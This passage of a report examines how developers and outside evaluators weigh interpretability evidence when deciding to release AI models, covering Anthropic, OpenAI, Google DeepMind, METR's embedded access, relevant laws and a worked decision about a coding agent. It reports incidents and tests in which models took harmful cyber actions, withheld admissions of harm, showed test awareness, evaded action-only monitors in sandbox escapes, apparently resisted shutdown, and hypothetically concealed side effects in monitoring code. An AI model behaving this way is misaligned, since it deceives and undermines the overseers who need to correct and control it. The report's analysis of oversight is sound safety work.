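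Other results suggest that both explanations may be partly right. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence only 1 percent of the time. The model also became less willing to admit possible harm as the session went on, which fits gradual self-persuasion. But when told that no operator would read its answer because it was a private note, it admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time instead of 13 percent, which suggests that it was sometimes holding back. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

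Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the same kind of evidence had misled the company in July. Evidence from the model's internals helped make Anthropic more cautious about those statements, though it was too weak to establish what the model believed.

### Changes to later models and tests

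The incidents changed Anthropic's tests more clearly than any earlier interpretability finding had. Its pre-release assessments now include the kind of cybersecurity exercise they had lacked. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one.

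The result for Opus 5 is a reason to be cautious about average scores. In its system card, Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. Both findings can be true, because an audit covering many ordinary forms of misbehaviour may reveal little about one unusual situation. Anthropic had also described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model while reporting that it was riskier than its predecessors. A more capable model with more freedom to act can do more damage even if it misbehaves less often.

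Evaluation awareness has remained a problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The measurement on Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema discusses used internal readouts to link awareness of a test to the model's choices. This is closer to what a reviewer needs than a count of such remarks, but the choices affected could range from using a more cautious phrase to deciding not to commit sabotage.

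### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's best-documented decisions rest on evidence other than interpretability. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, and later rated it Critical, because of its performance in cybersecurity tests and experts' assessments of the results. A finding about the model's motives would not have changed that rating, because OpenAI's threshold concerns only capability. When OpenAI researchers compared tests with real use of Codex, they measured evaluation awareness from the models' written reasoning. This method does not require interpreting activations, but it cannot detect the unspoken awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

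Google DeepMind argues in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model is unable to scheme effectively, so the company doesn't need to establish what the model's goals are. This is a reasonable way to avoid relying on immature interpretability methods, but the argument fails once a model passes tests of that ability. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google gave only a brief overview of its safety tests for the later Gemini 3 Pro and withheld many of the results, whereas Anthropic published about 150 pages on Claude Opus 4.5, though it also withheld some results.

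Both companies may have unpublished internal evidence. Google DeepMind, for example, has its own interpretability researchers. But an outside reviewer can credit only the evidence a developer discloses. In the decisions described here, neither company asked the public to accept a model as safe because of what it had found in the model's activations.

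## Who reviews the evidence and how much weight it gets

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company leaders decide whether to release a model. Outsiders can examine some of the evidence and publish objections, but none of the three companies' policies lets them stop a release. An interpretability finding therefore gets as much weight as those leaders think it deserves, unless someone with enough access can show that they have misjudged it.

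### Who decides

At Anthropic, in-house specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic's policy doesn't require them to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have approved it. The board and the trust must approve the decision themselves only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers already create.

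The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. As a check on these two people, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the officer. About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the policy requires a "strong argument" and that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so he thinks it rests mainly on trust in Anthropic.

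Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a critical capability level can become generally available only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. Neither company has published a rule for how much weight to give an interpretability result.

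### When Anthropic must ask outsiders

Anthropic has to commission an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated R&D threshold. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each declare that the public version leaves out too much, and the trust can request a review at any time.

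The first condition applies to particular models, so a finding about the company's overall pace and future models, like the one Anthropic made in November 2026, may not trigger a review.

The second condition makes sense for an argument that readers can follow from the text alone. It works less well for interpretability, because even if Anthropic published its full account of a probe, readers still could not run the probe on the model.

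Reviewers must have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The trust approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer have already decided. Anthropic hopes to move towards completing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

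The reviewers receive a report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. This lets them spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence described, but they may not be able to discover errors in the evidence itself.

### What it takes to check an interpretability claim

Suppose the coding agent's developer reports that a probe for concealment stayed below its alarm threshold in every session. To find out whether the probe responds when the agent does conceal something, a reviewer first has to run the agent on new inputs and record its activations. Stored activations from the developer's sessions would only be enough to recompute the scores.

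The reviewer also needs the probe, its training examples and the code that sets its threshold. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error in a much-cited deception probe by comparing the published method with the code, and nobody could have found it from the paper alone.

A developer can try many methods and report only the one that worked. If each of 20 useless probes has an independent 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The developer should therefore list the probes, features and baselines it tried and dropped.

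All this takes time. Anthropic's own interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on Claude Opus 4.6, using tools they already knew. Outsiders have sometimes had only days. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they began with two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A team that used agents to read activations in the same way would add another unreliable step to methods that already produce false explanations.

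METR has set a higher standard for independent experiments. It wants outsiders to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's early reviews of Anthropic depended largely on what the company told it. For the review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, interviews with key employees and written answers to its questions. METR also drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models' abilities.

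METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. Its main objection was that the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. This objection strengthens the case for interpretability, because if a model reaches a bad decision without deliberating in text, its activations may be one of the few places to look for the cause.

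METR also recommended changes to how Anthropic tracked incidents. The recommendation addressed a weakness, though better tracking might not have caught the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic missed for seven months.

METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR doubted the sensitivity of the alignment assessment and thought the reasoning was weak in several places. It had a similar complaint about the February Risk Report's section on automated research.

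METR has therefore tended to criticise Anthropic's arguments more than its ratings. This may partly be because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe even if an argument had a gap. METR relied on that weakness in 2025, but will be able to rely on it less as models improve. A gap that made little difference to Claude Opus 4's rating could determine the rating of a much stronger model.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

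On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see that information and publish their own evidence and conclusions.

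Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Not having the architecture could limit interpretability work. METR might still be able to run Anthropic's existing tools, but building an independent tool to read activations usually requires knowing how the model's layers fit together.

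METR also gained more freedom to publish. For METR's November review of the automated research section, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The new arrangement limits redactions to narrow categories set in advance. Anthropic cannot veto a report, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

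Not every evaluator has these rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and NDTV reports that evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

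Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes how Anthropic compares METR's access to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. A bank regulator can order a bank to change, whereas METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a release. Anthropic also chose METR and can replace it.

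### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. This account of the terms comes mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

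| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Speaks only to approved staff unless it involves OpenAI; cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
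| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model for good results) | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the survey of misalignment that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI approves the team; no publication of results on internal-only models |
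| Goodfire | Model internals, in order to monitor training and debug unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

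Critics consider the programme much weaker than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that outside researchers need to talk to employees to learn what they are missing. Mowshowitz also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

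OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standard yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and considers all four assessors good choices.

For interpretability, how the work is divided matters more than the Slack messages. Goodfire will study the models' internals most directly, but its main job is to help OpenAI improve the models. By contrast, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published a year earlier, described third-party assessment as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims. Goodfire's work could make the models safer. But any readings that OpenAI uses in training would no longer be independent evidence, so another assessor would need its own way to read the activations.

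### What the law requires

Scaling policies are voluntary. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. Three sets of public rules now call for evidence about catastrophic risk, but none requires a developer to examine a model's internal computation.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs it must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and must usually involve independent evaluators. The evaluations must cover both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. The Code's examples of suitable methods include red-teaming and model organisms. A developer can submit interpretability results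 but can also meet the requirement with other evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Evidence from inside the model might help establish such deception, but the law does not require anyone to look for it.

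As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It doesn't require interpretability evidence either.

Leaving interpretability out was reasonable. In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that governments should not yet require "brain scans" of AI models, because it was unclear what such a law should ask companies to do. He preferred requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before a release, so that companies could learn from each other and the public could see which ones were being more careful. But a developer that did no interpretability work could comply just by saying so.

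*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with stronger outside scrutiny. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Mandatory embedded evaluators would help with the access problem, which voluntary agreements have only partly solved, but would not settle how much weight an evaluator should give to a probe's results.

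### How much weight the evidence deserves

Amodei's 2025 essay gives the most ambitious answer. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to scan a model with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would then correct the model and scan it again, as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. He expects these scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy models at about ASL-4.

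Amodei's best argument is that a model's behaviour is least reliable as evidence when the worry is deception, so developers need other evidence. He also points out that interpretability can help before it is complete, because each advance makes some problems easier to find. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly that it would be a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

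The evidence so far is well short of that goal. In September 2026, Anthropic found its internal evidence about Claude Mythos 5 inconclusive even though it knew which incident to study. A scan before release would have to find problems without that knowledge. The longer forecast could still prove right. The medical comparison also has a weakness, because training can make a fault harder to detect, whereas a drug does not work by making a tumour harder to see.

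Neel Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will become highly reliable, but he still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer among several. A method that catches only some faults is useful if it catches faults that other methods miss. Interpretability can also help researchers understand strange behaviour after they notice it.

One objection is that the layers may fail together, particularly when every method examines the same conversations. Another is that adding layers gives developers no rule for when to stop. If no combination of methods can show that a very dangerous model is safe, a reviewer could accept everything Nanda argues and still conclude that the developer should not release it. His position is a good guide to reducing risk, but a developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

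Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, has changed its research to match this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explained that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose concrete problems, measure whether a method helps, and try simple methods before complicated ones. An earlier investigation by the team shows the appeal of this approach. A model had appeared to resist being shut down, and the researchers found, without needing a map of its circuits, that it was mostly confused about which instruction took priority. The resistance disappeared when they made the instructions clearer.

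The approach protects reviewers from impressive explanations that add nothing to a simple test. But researchers can measure progress only on problems where they can check the answer. They can't do that for a hidden goal no one knows about, so the methods that do well on today's tasks may not be the ones that would find it. If every team worked this way, more ambitious methods might not be ready when the simple ones stopped working.

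Jack Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team gives a different reason to look inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, good behaviour in familiar tests is weaker evidence than it appears of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Researchers might be able to tell from a model's internals whether training gave it a general disposition to be honest or only a habit of honesty in certain kinds of conversation.

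But interpretability has the same problem with unfamiliar situations, because activations recorded in one context may not show how the model would behave in another. Poor generalization is therefore also a reason to test models in more varied conditions, and the cybersecurity incidents support this.

### When models need to write less of their reasoning

Developers have been able to give interpretability a supporting role partly because they can follow much of a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning. That reasoning may be becoming less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes,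 recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This suggests that avoiding certain mistakes later in training may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning, because a better base model may also be better able to do without it.

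This affects Anthropic's claim that its models have weak covert capabilities, which is based partly on how poorly they perform when they cannot write down their reasoning. As that evidence weakens, reviewers can infer less from a clean transcript, and reading the model's activations becomes more valuable by comparison.

Interpretability does not become more accurate, however. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Researchers often use written reasoning to check what an internal reading means, so losing it may make interpretability harder to validate just as developers need it more. If developers lose one source of evidence, they may have to restrict what the model can do until they have a substitute.

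### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent and also use it to maintain the company's monitoring software. The agent behaves well in all 20,000 conversations of an automated audit. But a feature labelled "hiding something from a reviewer" is active in 12 of the 400 sessions in which the agent edits monitoring code.

Engineers check the 12 edits and find no sabotage. When researchers suppress the feature and rerun the sessions, the agent mentions an additional side effect of its edit in three of them, compared with one when they suppress a random direction of the same size. The agent may have been withholding information, or the feature may respond to the subject matter, since monitoring code is largely about people and programs that hide things.

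The weight of this finding depends on how much more often it would appear in a model that conceals things than in one that does not. Suppose the reviewer put the probability of a serious tendency to conceal at 2 percent after the behavioural tests. These figures are only illustrative:

| How many times likelier the finding is if the agent conceals things | Probability after the finding |
|---|---|
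| 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 17% |

Much of the disagreement about interpretability is about which row to use. A reviewer who thinks the label mostly reflects the subject would use the first row and barely change the assessment. A reviewer who has seen the feature predict concealment in other models might use the last row.

None of the people discussed above has ruled on a case like this, but their arguments suggest different responses:

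| Position | What the reviewer would probably do |
|---|---|
| Amodei's diagnostic test | Treat the finding as an abnormal scan and look for the cause before release. Do not count a later clean scan as proof of safety until researchers have shown that the method is reliable. |
| Nanda's layers of defence | Treat it as a warning from one imperfect layer. Strengthen the others, for example by having people review every edit to monitoring code, and release if the remaining risk is acceptable. |
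| Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach | Find the simplest experiment that would separate the two explanations. Give the feature little weight if it does not help predict what the agent does. |
| Lindsey's concern about generalization | Test whether the agent's honesty in ordinary coding extends to monitoring code, using many new tasks of that kind. |
| Declining visible reasoning | Measure how well the agent can do the work without writing down its reasoning. The better it does, the less a clean transcript should count against the finding. |

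All five reviewers could agree on one experiment. The researchers write 40 tasks in which a correct edit unavoidably disables some logging, and 40 tasks about similar code in which it does not. They check whether the agent mentions the lost logging, and whether the feature is more active when the agent doesn't. If the feature is about equally active in both sets and does not predict omissions, it probably responds to the subject of the code. If the feature is active mainly when the agent fails to mention the lost logging, and suppressing the feature makes the agent report the loss, the developer has strong evidence of concealment and should hold the release.

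The reviewers would disagree most if the experiment were inconclusive. Someone who shares Amodei's hopes for interpretability might want to delay the release until researchers understood the feature. Nanda's argument would support going ahead with extra safeguards, and a strict pragmatist might disregard the finding.

The best choice in this example is probably to release the agent for ordinary coding but keep it away from the company's monitoring software. All 12 sessions involved monitoring code, where concealment would do the most harm, and people can keep maintaining that code at a modest cost. The developer should not simply retrain the agent until the feature stops activating. It should also give an outside reviewer the 12 transcripts, the activations and the failed experiments, and let the reviewer publish a disagreement.
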